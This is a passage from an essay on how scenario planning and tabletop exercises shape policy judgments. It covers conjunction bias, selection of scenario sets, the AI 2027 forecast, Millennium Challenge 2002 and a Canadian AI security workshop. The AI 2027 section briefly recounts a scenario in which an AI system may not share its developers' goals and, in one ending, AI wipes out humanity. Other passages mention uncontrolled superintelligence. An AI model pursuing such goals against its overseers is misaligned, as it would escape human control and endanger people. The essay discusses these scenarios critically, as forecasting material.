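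The Centre for Future Generations also makes a weaker claim, that futures without disruption are unlikely. This is easier to defend, but the support comes mostly from current events. The Centre cites strikes by Hollywood writers and actors, American controls on chip exports, and the language-learning company Duolingo, which makes teams show that AI can't do a job before they hire someone. These are reasonable examples, and they would be equally good evidence if nobody had written any scenarios.

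The method built in some of the conclusion. The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 factors that might matter to major decisions and cut them to nine that were as causally independent as possible. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold, which gave 2⁹ = 512 combinations. It cut rapid uptake of AI and large job losses because it judged that both follow mainly from how capable AI is and how developers compete. It therefore never varied the speed of adoption independently, although that speed largely determines whether a transformation is rapid. The British office makes a similar assumption in its scenarios, but concedes that capability could rise while adoption stays low, for instance because of laws or organisational habits.

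The Centre then examined pairs and triplets of answers and discarded combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. Each discarded pair rules out 128 of the 512 combinations. The Centre left out futures in which powerful open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) spread without large-scale misuse. It says it did this "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers, and because it wanted a manageable number of scenarios.

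This makes the set a poor guide to whether governments should restrict such models. In the ending called "Decentralised mayhem", a research collective strips the safeguards from an open-weight model, hackers use the uncensored versions in a wave of cyberattacks, and the US, EU and China ban the publication of large models. Someone considering a ban would also want to know what would be lost if the attacks never came. "A bright winter" helps a little, since open models do a lot of good there, but they are older and smaller models that nobody proposes to ban.

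The Centre deserves credit for publishing more than the stories, because the extra material makes this criticism possible and gives readers more reason to trust the set. It defined every factor it kept, explained why it dropped the others, and published several of the combinations it discarded. It also acknowledged that people judge plausibility differently, took comments from 20 experts, and changed the set in response to some of them. The Centre had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but after hearing from the experts it added a second ending in which the great powers settle into a long stand-off.

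Overlap among the experts is also a reason not to read too much into agreement between sets. If several sets agree that some danger is likely, this may partly be because the same people reviewed them. The Centre's group included two members of the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, and at least two people who advised the Centre also advised on the British update.

### Middle scenarios and extreme ones

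Readers tend to take the middle of three ordered scenarios as the forecast. A busy reader of Korinek's three, for example, could easily conclude that AI will match human abilities in about twenty years. Consumer researchers have found that people often favour the middle product in a range, and will switch to a different one if a new extreme makes it the middle. I expect the same tendency with scenarios.

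The British update groups its five scenarios into three paths, in which progress in AI capability slows, continues or takes off. The office describes the middle path as a continuation of current trends. It says none of the scenarios is a prediction and gives no likelihoods, but readers who are told that one path continues current trends will naturally plan around that path.

The rule for combining scenarios can let one of them determine the decision. Suppose a ministry has scenarios in which 10,000, 50,000 and 200,000 workers need retraining. It wants the number of training places with the smallest total mismatch across the three, counting an empty place and an untrained worker as equally bad. The best number is 50,000, with a total mismatch of 40,000 + 0 + 150,000 = 190,000. It would still be 50,000 if the outer scenarios were 45,000 and 55,000, but it would rise to 80,000 if only the middle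 scenario changed, to 80,000. With this rule, whoever writes the middle scenario chooses the size of the programme, and the other two only make it look as if the ministry considered a wide range.

Extreme scenarios can also make the centre look moderate. Officials who want 50,000 places might find that number easier to defend beside a scenario that needs 200,000 than beside one that needs 30,000. One advantage of a two-by-two grid is that it has no middle cell. But its designers can still make three of the cells so unpleasant that readers pick the fourth, and the exercise then becomes an argument for whatever policy seems to lead there.

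### Twelve attacks out of fifteen

Authors can also weight a set toward one kind of event by including many versions of it. In 2004 the Homeland Security Council, which advised the American president, produced 15 national planning scenarios for emergencies. Twelve were terrorist attacks, and the other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. *Homeland Security* (2005), by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that some state and local officials and outside experts objected to the number of attacks and doubted that the scenarios were plausible.

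Federal officials had a serious defence. They had left out industrial accidents and floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster, because responders already knew how to deal with them or another scenario called for the same skills. They looked at consequences rather than probabilities because nobody could say how likely a terrorist attack was. They also said they had never meant the list to rank risks.

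*The National Preparedness System* (Bea, 2005) quotes the official explanation that catastrophic weapons predominated in the scenarios because they posed the gravest threat and the country was least prepared for them. The projected harms it lists support this only in part. The hurricane kills 1,000 people, and seven of the twelve terrorist attacks kill fewer than that. Two of those seven, a cyberattack and the deliberate infection of livestock, kill nobody. These seven were hardly the gravest threats, though the country may still have been least prepared for some of them.

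Whether the imbalance did harm depends on how officials used the scenarios. They listed the tasks responders would face in each scenario, more than 1,600 in all after removing duplicates. They narrowed these to about 300 critical tasks and then to 36 capabilities, such as search and rescue. GAO found that 30 of the 36 were useful in natural and accidental disasters as well as attacks. When people use scenarios to build a list like this, the twelfth attack scenario distorts the result little, because it mostly repeats tasks already there. It distorts decisions far more if people count scenarios, as the minister does, or divide money and training in proportion to them.

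Much of the money went to terrorism, but probably not because of the scenarios. Congress and the president had already told the Department of Homeland Security to give terrorism special emphasis. The official *National Planning Scenarios* document allowed other bodies to write supplementary scenarios, but Bea notes that under the 2005 grant rules, exercises funded through certain federal programmes had to be about terrorism. A fire chief who wrote a flood scenario could not have used those grants to practise it.

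Hurricane Katrina struck New Orleans a few weeks after GAO's report came out. The planners had included a scenario in which a hurricane hits a major city and forces a million people to leave, so a missing scenario can't explain the poor response.

### Choosing a fairer set

One remedy is to declare the axes before anyone tests a policy on the scenarios. Organisers can publish what each end of an axis means, the grounds for discarding a combination, and who will choose among the rest. They should still be able to make changes later if events require them. The Centre, for example, revised an ending after Chinese developers released strong open-weight models. But organisers should record each change and the reason for it.

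Declaring the axes does not guarantee that they are good ones, because someone who knows the subject can often predict which axes will favour a policy and declare those. Organisers should therefore also name the uncertainty most likely to reverse the decision, and include two scenarios that differ on it but as little as possible on everything else. For a ban on powerful open-weight models, one scenario would have large-scale misuse and the other would not. For the health department, both scenarios would have high capability, but adoption would be fast in one and slow in the other. The British set has only the version with fast adoption.

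Organisers can also use a rule to select diverse futures, rather than rely on anyone's sense of what is interesting. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) automate this in *Polyscene*. They argue that workshops consider too few factors, carry the biases of the experts in the room, and take too much effort to repeat when conditions change. In their system, an analyst lists the possible events, what each one changes, and which factors count as drivers (those that distinguish one future from another). The program starts from the situation on a given date and searches for every distinct combination of driver values that a limited number of events can produce. It returns one scenario for each combination and doesn't rank them by likelihood, so familiar futures get no advantage.

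The system was tested on six countries, which form 15 pairs that might go to war. Starting from 1 January 2021 and allowing five events, the program produced a set of eight narratives in which five of the pairs fought. Three wars broke out among these countries in the next five years, and the set included all three. Five pairs drawn at random would include all three only about 2% of the time. This is encouraging, but the system was built after the wars had started, and it is hard to write rules for a conflict without being influenced by how it turned out. In a second test, on shipping, the scenarios for the Suez Canal included the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of ships from the Red Sea from December 2023, but not the production stoppages of January 2024.

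A cruder check uses only the published scores. Adding up the differences between two scenarios on all six British scales gives a distance between 0 and 24. The 2026 set is fairly well spread, with an average distance of 11.6 between scenarios, compared with 9.6 for scenarios scored at random. The closest pair is Transformation Economy and Take-Off, the same two that decided the minister's result. But the check depends on the quality of the scores. In the first set, the two scenarios that the office merged for overlapping were the second most distant of the ten pairs. Polyscene has a similar weakness, since it treats two futures as different only if they differ on the drivers that the analyst picked. Neither method would reveal that the contested question is missing.

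People who oppose the policy are more likely to notice a missing future, so organisers could let them write a scenario. Shell's planners did a version of this themselves with "phantom" scenarios in which the oil crisis came late. Opponents would probably do it better, because they want the scenario to succeed. The developers of open-weight models, for example, have a strong reason to describe the future that the Centre for Future Generations left out. The Centre kept people with direct industry ties out of its expert group to protect its independence from commercial interests. That is a good reason not to let them choose the whole set, but they could still have contributed one scenario under their own names. The organisers could hold it to the same tests of consistency as the rest, and publish their reasons if they rejected it.

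## How detailed stories change estimates of likelihood

Good writers add detail to the scenarios that organisers have chosen. They name the company, the month and the official who resigns. Each detail makes the scenario less likely to come true, because one more thing has to happen, yet readers often find the longer version easier to believe.

### More detail, less probability

Suppose an adviser writes the minister a story about her coding courses. An AI company releases a cheap coding agent, which the adviser thinks is 70% likely. If it does, there is a 60% chance that large employers adopt the agent within two years. If they adopt it, there is a 70% chance that they stop hiring junior programmers, and if they stop, an 80% chance that most of her graduates can't find work. Every step is more likely than not, but the chance of the whole story is

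0.7 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.24

The adviser then adds that the first employer to stop hiring is a bank. If the chance of that is 20%, the story's probability falls below 5%. But the minister can now picture the story more easily and may well be more worried.

She needs to know how likely her graduates are to struggle for any reason, including a recession or a badly designed course. That probability must be at least 24%, because the adviser's first story is one way they could struggle. She can't tell from the story how much higher the probability is.

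In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) gave the name "conjunction fallacy" to the mistake of judging two things together more probable than one of them alone. Their best-known example describes Linda, a former student activist. Of 142 undergraduates, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. Practising doctors made the same mistake 91% of the time on a similar question about symptoms.

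In July 1982 they also questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The geometric mean, which limits the effect of a few high answers, was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. So the forecasters judged the longer story more than three times as likely, although it could not come true without the shorter one.

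The gap was smaller when the added detail was something people would have thought of anyway. The forecasters put the chance of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and at 0.36% when the question also mentioned a dramatic rise in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that a large fall in consumption already brings a price rise to mind. If they are right, the details that raise a reader's estimate most are plausible causes the reader had not considered, which are the kind scenario writers look for.

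Their explanation is that people judge how well the parts of a story fit together. When a story supplies a cause, readers naturally ask how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, and the answer raises their estimate of both occurring. The minister might focus on the 80% chance that her graduates will struggle if hiring stops, and give too little thought to whether hiring will stop.

The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group of forecasters saw only one version of the question. Those who saw the short version had nothing to contrast it with, so we can't excuse the forecasters by supposing that they read it as asking about a suspension without an invasion.

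The two averages contradict each other, but the experiment does not show that 0.14% was the better estimate. Perhaps the forecasters who saw the short question forgot about Poland, and the longer one reminded the others of a real danger. Tversky and Kahneman also say that they built their problems to elicit the error, so their results cannot show how often it occurs in ordinary planning. And answering a one-sentence question is very different from discussing a forty-page scenario for a day.

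Small changes to a question can greatly reduce the error. When students were asked about a survey of men in British Columbia, 65% gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had a heart attack. The error rate fell to 31% when other students first estimated how many of the men were over 55. Asking about 100 men instead of percentages reduced it to 25%, and making both changes reduced it to 11%. An organiser could similarly ask readers to imagine 100 futures and estimate in how many of them each step of the story happens, before judging how likely the whole story is. Nobody has shown that this works for long scenarios, but it takes little effort to try.

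### Imagining more branches

Writing several stories to keep any one from getting all the attention can make every outcome seem more likely. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who collected political experts' forecasts over many years, tested something like this and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). According to *Mind Wide Open*, a summary by the economist Bryan Caplan on Bet On It, Tetlock had experts imagine many scenarios for the break-up of Canada and for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, the probabilities they gave to the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards they rated every outcome as more likely, and the average total for Canada was 158%.

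Dividing every estimate by 1.58, which would turn a stated 40% into about 25%, would correct the estimates only if the exercise had inflated them all by the same proportion. But experts probably raise their estimates most for the branches they have spent the most time imagining.

The experts also became less accurate, because they raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. The effect was worst among specialists in the subject who were what Tetlock calls "foxes", people who draw on many ideas. Foxes usually forecast better than "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, but here the hedgehogs' habit of dismissing strange possibilities protected them. This is a problem for scenario workshops, because most organisers would pick open-minded specialists.

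Caplan concludes that scenario consultants are overconfident about their own method, but the evidence for that is weaker than it looks. Canada stayed together, so anyone who came to think a break-up more likely became less accurate. But in 1995 Quebec came within about a percentage point of voting for independence, and if a few more voters had changed sides, the same exercise might have looked farsighted. Two subjects are also too few to show whether scenarios make forecasts worse in general. Probabilities that total 158% are stronger evidence against the method, because they are wrong whatever happened to Canada. That error matters less to an organisation that uses scenarios to look for weaknesses in a plan and gets its probabilities from somewhere else.

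### Do scenarios improve judgment?

The experiments most favourable to scenario planning test whether it makes people less overconfident or helps them choose better. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found only three earlier experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgment, and all three used students.

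In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Schoemaker had MBA students forecast quantities such as profit margins or market share and give a range around each forecast. They gave wider ranges after using scenarios. Schoemaker argues that scenarios may work by using one bias to counter another. People are usually too sure of their forecasts, and a vivid story makes them take other outcomes more seriously, for the same reason it leads them into the conjunction fallacy.

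That would reconcile the result with Tetlock's. A story that makes an event seem more likely helps people who had underestimated it, but worsens estimates that were already about right. But Schoemaker's study had no control group, and a wider range is only better if the original was too narrow. In a 1996 study with a control group, Kuhn and Sniezek asked psychology students for long-range forecasts of things like world population and the murder rate in Chicago, and those who had read scenarios were more confident than those who hadn't.

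Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, ran an experiment with 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but, as Phadnis and colleagues note, the students rated their own decisions. People who have worked through an elaborate process may rate the resulting decision highly whether or not it is good.

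Phadnis and colleagues ran three workshops at American transport agencies to study experts giving advice on real decisions. The agencies wanted to know which freight projects would be worth having over the next 30 years. The experts included owners of haulage firms, transport executives and government planners. In the first two workshops, participants said which projects they would support and how sure they were before seeing any scenario, again after a morning spent on one scenario, and again after an afternoon comparing all the scenarios.

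At a port considering 15 projects, experts had changed 198 of their 285 judgments by the end of the day, but their average confidence hardly moved, from 81.1% to 81.4%. Scenarios therefore don't seem to reliably reduce overconfidence.

The morning's results matter more for anyone who reads only one scenario. The researchers had assigned experts to scenarios at random within each type of employer. When experts changed their view of a project, they usually moved in the direction their scenario favoured. Of the changed judgments about projects that were useful in the expert's scenario, 63% became more favourable, and of those about projects that were wasteful in it, 69% became less favourable. Experts who had been completely certain beforehand changed their answers about half as often as average.

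This result is partly circular. A project counted as useful in a scenario if the experts assigned to that scenario voted that way, so an expert who had come to like a project also helped classify it as useful. The experts also spent the morning in discussion and may have persuaded each other. But their advice to a port authority still seems to have depended partly on which brochure they were emailed a few days earlier.

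In the third workshop, experts chose between building specific projects and more flexible ways of spending the money. They picked the least flexible option 65% of the time before the exercise and 50% of the time after seeing several scenarios. Scenario planners would probably hope for this shift. However, the workshops had no control group and included a discussion of which investments would do well across the scenarios, so a good talk on the merits of flexibility might have had the same effect.

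Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, studied a related problem using a laboratory game in which players had to change strategy to succeed. Analysing several scenarios reduced the harm from sticking to a strategy that used to work. Because the game rewarded change, the result can't show whether the same players would also have abandoned a strategy they should have kept.

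None of these studies followed a decision long enough to see whether it turned out well. They give some reason to use several scenarios rather than one if the aim is to make people less attached to a plan, but little reason to trust how likely a scenario seems to someone who has just read it.

### AI 2027

The best-known scenario about advanced AI is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. A team led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it as a mostly month-by-month story. An American company called OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up its own research, and China steals one of these systems early in 2027. By the autumn, OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, has made its research 50 times faster. OpenBrain's staff aren't sure that Agent-4 shares their goals, but a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

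The story then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain presses on, and AI wipes out humanity around 2030. In the other, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds safer systems, which leaves a small group of people with enormous power. The two endings show what is at stake in that one choice, but they share everything that comes before it. Neither covers the possibility that AI won't speed up research so quickly.

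The authors did not think 2027 was more likely than not. Kokotajlo told readers of the AI Futures Project blog that the group had published probability distributions spread over several years. His median date for AI of this kind, the date by which he gave it an even chance of arriving, was 2028, and he recalled that his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2030 or 2032. A year can be the most likely one even if most of the probability falls after it. In November 2025 Kokotajlo said that progress had been somewhat slower than in the story and his median was now around 2030.

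Many readers remembered only the year in the title. One of them told Kokotajlo that he had given everyone a year, or maybe two, before something irreversible happened. Kokotajlo called this uncharitable. The reader answered that plenty of people thought the group was confident about 2027, that it had become known for that date, and that it should put a running record of its forecasts on its front page. That seems a good suggestion. The group had published its uncertainty from the start, but readers remember a story more easily than the probability distributions that come with it.

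Another reader of the blog listed some public criticisms. The economist Tyler Cowen thought the authors should have submitted the work to a journal, and the writer Zvi Mowshowitz replied that the public argument about it was the peer review. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, called the work a narrative masquerading as forecasting, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy disputed its timelines. In the same discussion, a hardware engineer objected that chip factories and robots improve one physical prototype at a time, no matter how fast software advances.

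Perhaps the most useful criticism concerned the mathematics. In June 2025 a blogger called titotal took apart the forecasting model that accompanied the story. One version of the model assumed that each doubling of AI's time horizon (the length of task it can complete) takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, then all the later ones, however many there are, fit within

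4 + 4 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.9² + … = 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

The time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months whether it starts at an hour or at a second. A forecast that depends so little on what AI can do today needs a good argument for the shape of its curve, and titotal thought this forecast lacked one. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms, and the group released a new model that December.

Progress could still be fast even if the curve is flawed. According to METR figures that the British government cites, the time horizon doubled about every three months between March 2024 and February 2026. But titotal could make this criticism only because the authors had published a model, with equations that critics can check line by line. If critics have only a story, they can say only that they find it implausible.

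The *New York Times* covered *AI 2027*, and in May 2025 the American vice president, JD Vance, told one of the newspaper's columnists that he had read it. Neither fact shows that it changed a decision. Kokotajlo says the group's first priority is to be correct, its second is to explain its ideas to a wide audience, and reaching particular powerful groups is "maybe third". *AI 2027* was therefore meant more to change how people think about AI than to inform a particular decision.

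Officials can use a scenario without believing it will happen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), compares forecasts of advanced AI to the contingencies that defence planners prepare for. Planners work out how to respond to a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how probable it is. Officials can sensibly use *AI 2027* in the same way, because its exact sequence of events was always very unlikely. The probability that matters to a government is the combined probability of all futures in which AI speeds up its own development and nobody is sure it is safe.

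Governments still need some idea of how likely each contingency is when they decide how much to spend on it. Sarma and colleagues also want independent researchers to test the models behind influential forecasts of rapid AI progress, as researchers do with climate models. Such tests would help governments judge likelihood more than further debate about whether a forecast's story is believable.

### Writing out a policy's path

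*AI 2027* described what its authors expected to happen, not what they wanted. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* explains why the group decided to follow it with a scenario about how the US government should act. The essay argues that anyone who proposes an AI policy should try to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better, and should treat being unable to do so as a serious warning about the policy.

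The group's best example is its own attempt to write a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development before either has a system that could outperform the best human programmers. While writing it, the group realised that each country would need to check that the other had really stopped, and that much of the technology for doing so did not exist. It went back and added, earlier in the story, a crash programme to develop that technology. The group says this also changed its view of what governments should prioritise now.

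Few scenario exercises have led to a change as clear as this one. A list of arguments for a pause might never have exposed the problem, because "verify compliance" looks like a small item there. Writing a story requires specifying who verifies compliance, in what year, and with what equipment that already exists by then.

The essay applies the same method to other proposals. People who want America to beat China to advanced AI often don't say what America would do with its lead, but they have to when they write a story about it. Someone who proposes a treaty may forget that each country will look for ways to cheat. The essay suggests asking at every step of the story whether each actor has already done whatever best serves its interests.

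One reader objected that governments often act on ego or whim, citing President Trump's tariffs. Kokotajlo replied that a plan that needs a major actor to go against its own incentives isn't necessarily hopeless, but its author should say so and explain why the actor would do it. This is a fair answer, and it makes the test more useful because it exposes a hidden assumption to dispute. Another reader thought that people writing these stories also take for granted who has the authority to order and enforce a pause. The group's own example suggests that writing the story can bring out such assumptions, but only if the author stops to ask about them.

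### When the author decides what works

One objection is that people who write a story about their own policy can make the policy succeed. The AI Futures Project found that its pause needed verification technology, so it added a programme to develop it. A main uncertainty about the policy is whether that programme would succeed in time, but in a story the writer chooses the outcome.

The group accepts part of this. It says a plausible success story "isn't enough for the policy to be good overall", and compares the story to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. A client shouldn't hire a builder just for having a blueprint, but can reasonably reject one who has none.

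Suppose, for illustration, that half of all proposals are good, and that a skilled advocate can write a convincing success story for 95% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones. A proposal with a convincing story then has a 54% chance of being good, barely above the original 50%, while a proposal without one has a 20% chance. Outsiders therefore learn much more when an advocate fails to write the story than when the advocate succeeds, but advocates who fail are the least likely to publish.

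The test is more useful to the advocates, who see their own failed drafts. That fits the verification example, in which the authors found and fixed the gap. But they kept the pause. The exercise improved their plan, and nothing in the essay suggests it could have led them to abandon the plan.

A success story also makes it easy to overlook how many ways a plan can fail. Suppose a plan has ten steps and each has a 95% chance of working. The whole plan has about a 40% chance of failing, though no single step is likely to be the cause. A writer can describe success in one story but would need ten to cover the failures, and each of those would seem a little far-fetched. Tversky and Kahneman warned that judging probabilities by scenarios favours the successful execution of a plan over its failure.

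Authors can tilt a story against other people's policies too. The essay considers what laws that make AI companies liable for harm would do in the world of *AI 2027*. They seem to do very little once OpenBrain has to choose between trusting Agent-4 and losing its lead to China. But that result depends on the choice to make the main danger a race to build AI that nobody can control. If the main danger were criminals misusing AI, and the courts still worked normally, liability might do a lot of good. The essay concedes this, and says that such disagreements about which future is more plausible are worth having.

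The essay is less careful about retraining. It imagines AI that automates all knowledge work and then solves robotics, and concludes that "re-skilling" is a bad proposal because AI can also do the jobs that people retrain for. The minister's courses would certainly fail in that future, but some might work well in the British government's Slow Burn scenario, where job losses stay within a few sectors. The conclusion that retraining is a poor answer to full automation follows almost directly from the premise, and the minister still has to work out how likely full automation is before her graduates retire.

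A good check has been proposed for policies that are only meant to help a little. After finding a story in which the policy matters, its advocate should ask how far the story departs from the future they usually expect. If it departs a long way, that suggests the story is unlikely, even if it is convincing. The check would be stronger if advocates wrote down what they expect first, since people can easily persuade themselves afterwards that they always expected the future in which their policy works.

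The AI Futures Project acknowledges other problems with writing scenarios. Writers can't easily show which parts of a story they are sure of, because nobody writes that the United States nationalises an AI company "with 38% probability". Writing a scenario can also make them more confident while they are still confused about parts they skipped over. They may come to think the story more likely because they have imagined it in such detail, much as Tetlock's experts did with Canada. To address these problems, the group uses outside reviewers and writes many scenarios with different starting points. Reviewers can catch gaps, but more scenarios from the same authors will probably share the beliefs that led them to the policy.

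Letting opponents write part of the story would help more, just as they could contribute a scenario to a set. Someone who opposes the pause could choose the month in which the verification programme fails. With the invented numbers above, suppose that 90% of good proposals survive this editing but only 40% of bad ones do. A proposal that survives would then have a 69% chance of being good, compared with 54% when the advocate wrote the whole story. The AI Futures Project already does something similar in its tabletop exercises, where each participant plays an actor with its own goals and the organisers can't simply decide what China does next.

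## Running a tabletop exercise

In a tabletop exercise, people play decision-makers as a scenario unfolds. Unlike the characters in a written story such as *AI 2027*, they can refuse to do what the plot requires. But the organisers still choose the roles, the starting situation and the rules, so they have many ways to get the result they want.

### Roles, moves and rulings

Organisers give each player a role and describe an opening situation. The players then make moves by saying what they order, offer or refuse. An umpire decides what happens next, using judgment, dice or a computer model, and the players respond to the new situation. After a few rounds, they step out of their roles for a debrief, where they discuss what they did and why.

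Suppose the minister's officials play out her adviser's story about the cheap coding agent. One official plays the minister, and others play the finance ministry, the colleges that teach her courses and the AI company. The exercise opens just after three large employers have stopped hiring junior programmers. The official playing the minister moves the money to courses on managing AI systems. The finance player objects that this needs approval, but nobody in the room knows whose. The umpire rules that getting approval takes four months, by which time another class has enrolled in coding.

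One session is enough to show that these officials don't know who has to approve the change, and they can find out the next morning. It can also produce a move that nobody expected, which is worth considering even if it comes up only once. For example, the company might offer to retrain the graduates itself in return for the colleges' data.

The session can't show how likely the delay is, because the four months came from the umpire. Playing again doesn't solve this. If the rules give the ministry a 30% chance of getting approval in time, it will succeed in about 300 of a thousand sessions, but that result only reproduces the probability someone wrote into the rules.

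Repeating an exercise is more useful for learning how people choose, but it takes many sessions. If half of all groups would make a particular choice, there is still a one in 16 chance that it will turn up in all of four sessions. Players also know that nobody will lose a job or a war over their choices. Brookings' *The rise of the futurists* groups war-gaming with other methods that consider the impact of events rather than their probability, and warns that they avoid some errors of judgment but remain open to many biases.

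### Millennium Challenge 2002

The US military's Millennium Challenge 2002 is the best-known exercise in which organisers overrode an unwelcome result. It was far larger than a tabletop exercise but had the same parts. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes more than 13,500 personnel at 25 locations, with live and simulated forces fighting the same war. The exercise cost $250 million, according to the National Security Archive (2024). The command wanted to assess "rapid decisive operations", the idea that American forces with better information could defeat an enemy quickly by striking the points that mattered most.

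Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, led the opposing side, called Red. He set out his complaints in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (Van Riper, 2002), which the Pentagon partly declassified in 2024, eleven years after a researcher requested it. The report quotes the command's own analysis plan, which defined success as validating, refining, modifying or revising the concept and did not include abandoning it.

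In the scenario, set in 2007, Van Riper played a general who controlled the south of a Gulf country. The American side, called Blue, rebuffed his offers to talk and sent him demands with a deadline of 27 July. He knew Blue could intercept electronic messages, so he sent his most sensitive orders by courier and had airfields signal to pilots with lights. Early on the 27th he saw more amphibious ships coming through the straits, decided Blue was about to attack, and struck first. OODA Loop, a security website, describes his target as a fleet of 16 American warships and amphibious vessels.

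A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience of surface warfare judged that Blue had lost major warships and four amphibious ships. The exercise's controllers ruled that only four ships had sunk, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. According to Van Riper, they based this on the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF to continue the exercise". Some correction was justified, because a software flaw had stopped Blue's ships from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. But when the officer removed every hit by such a missile, only one of the lost ships, the cruiser Antietam, survived.

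From 29 July the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave orders directly to Red's forces. The simulation had to match live events already on the schedule, but Blue had not yet cleared the way for its landings, so the controllers had Red switch on air-defence radars to absorb Blue's strikes. They also refused to let Van Riper use nerve gas if Blue invaded, saying it did not fit his character. When his staff asked again, the controllers said Blue's response would be too classified for the exercise.

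On 5 August, Blue's planners found that their force was too weak to take four defended islands, so the controllers had the defenders of two islands surrender. Blue also couldn't find Van Riper's character, so the controllers scripted his location every day until Blue killed him, as planned, on 9 August.

Van Riper concluded that the result of Millennium Challenge 2002 was "preordained" from at least 31 July, and that U.S. Joint Forces Command could credibly present the exercise only as training. He also told the *Army Times* that it was "rigged". The command's final report called it the "most extensive and realistic assessment of our concepts to date". But the command acknowledged in its review that it had constrained free play so that the American side would win, according to Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002*.

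The two sides therefore agreed on the most important fact but disagreed about whether the exercise still counted as an assessment. Van Riper's argument is stronger. The command had a good reason to refloat the fleet, because stopping after the first attack would have wasted the time of thousands of people who had come to train. But it could have recorded the attack as a result, restarted play, and treated everything afterwards as training.

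Van Riper was hardly neutral, and he could see only part of the exercise. He complained that Blue had put out almost no propaganda, but the controllers later told him that Blue had produced a lot and nobody had passed it on to Red. His report is more convincing because he rated several of the restrictions on him as minor.

The attack revealed a weakness in how Blue used its intelligence. According to an assessment dated 15 July, Red's training was consistent with a plan to hit a major American ship with many weapons almost at once, yet Blue was still unprepared for such an attack. Planners could have worked on that problem without knowing how likely the attack was. The attack doesn't show how a real fleet would have fared, because the software made some of Blue's defences too weak but also gave Blue missile defences that the Navy did not yet have.

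War on the Rocks' *Six Rules for Wargaming*, co-written by a member of the opposing team, says that people who teach wargaming have long used the exercise as an example of how not to run one. The exercise's effect on policy is less clear. OODA Loop reports that Van Riper later called on the command to say publicly how the exercise had influenced the Pentagon's view of one of the concepts it tested. The same question is worth asking after any exercise.

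### Canada's workshop on AI and national security

On 26 March 2025, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, hosted the meeting with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. According to Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios*, participants received a background paper, discussed scenarios for 2030 in groups, and met for a closing session. The account mentions no moves or umpire, so this was a structured discussion rather than a game.

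Combining five paths for AI's capabilities, two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers gave 30 scenarios to choose from. The organisers kept five, favouring extreme ones because they thought these were more challenging and that governments usually neglected them. AI stalls in one scenario, and in another it stops just short of matching people at everything. The other three feature superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Rivals control it in one, a single actor in another, and nobody in the third.

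Cass-Beggs and da Mota's "overarching finding" is that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including superintelligence within five years. That may be good advice, but it was also the premise of the exercise. They also recommend international cooperation, and Cass-Beggs had already co-written a proposal for an international convention on AI in 2024. Participants called for cooperation too, so the recommendation did not come only from the authors. But the participants had spent the day on scenarios the hosts had picked, so their agreement is weak evidence for the proposal.

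An appendix summarises what each group discussed, so readers can compare it with the recommendations. The main text says participants raised the idea of preventing anyone from developing even human-level AI until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. The appendix's account of the group that discussed uncontrolled superintelligence is narrower, and describes international agreements to avoid that particular outcome.

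The most revealing result came from comparing two versions of the scenario, each with a single controllable superintelligence. When the United States controlled it, participants debated whether the superintelligence might solve major problems, though they also worried about a nuclear first strike or a military coup. When China controlled it, they identified no benefits, and some said it would mean the end of the world. Participants regarded the United States as an ally. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed that, some suggested hoping to be on America's good side.

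The hosts had not written that answer into the scenario. The answer suggests that some participants had no plan for a powerful and unfriendly United States, and Canadian officials could start to work on one. But the hosts describe only one such day, so a different 30 people might have had a better answer.

### Intelligence Rising

In Intelligence Rising, an older exercise, teams of players represent the American and Chinese governments and large AI developers, and compete to build more advanced systems. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), which introduced an early version, lists several purposes for such games, including finding critical decision points and gaps in research, as well as raising awareness and promoting "shared visions for beneficial AI". A game can do all of these, but organisers who want players to leave with a particular vision have less reason to welcome a session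 that undermines it.

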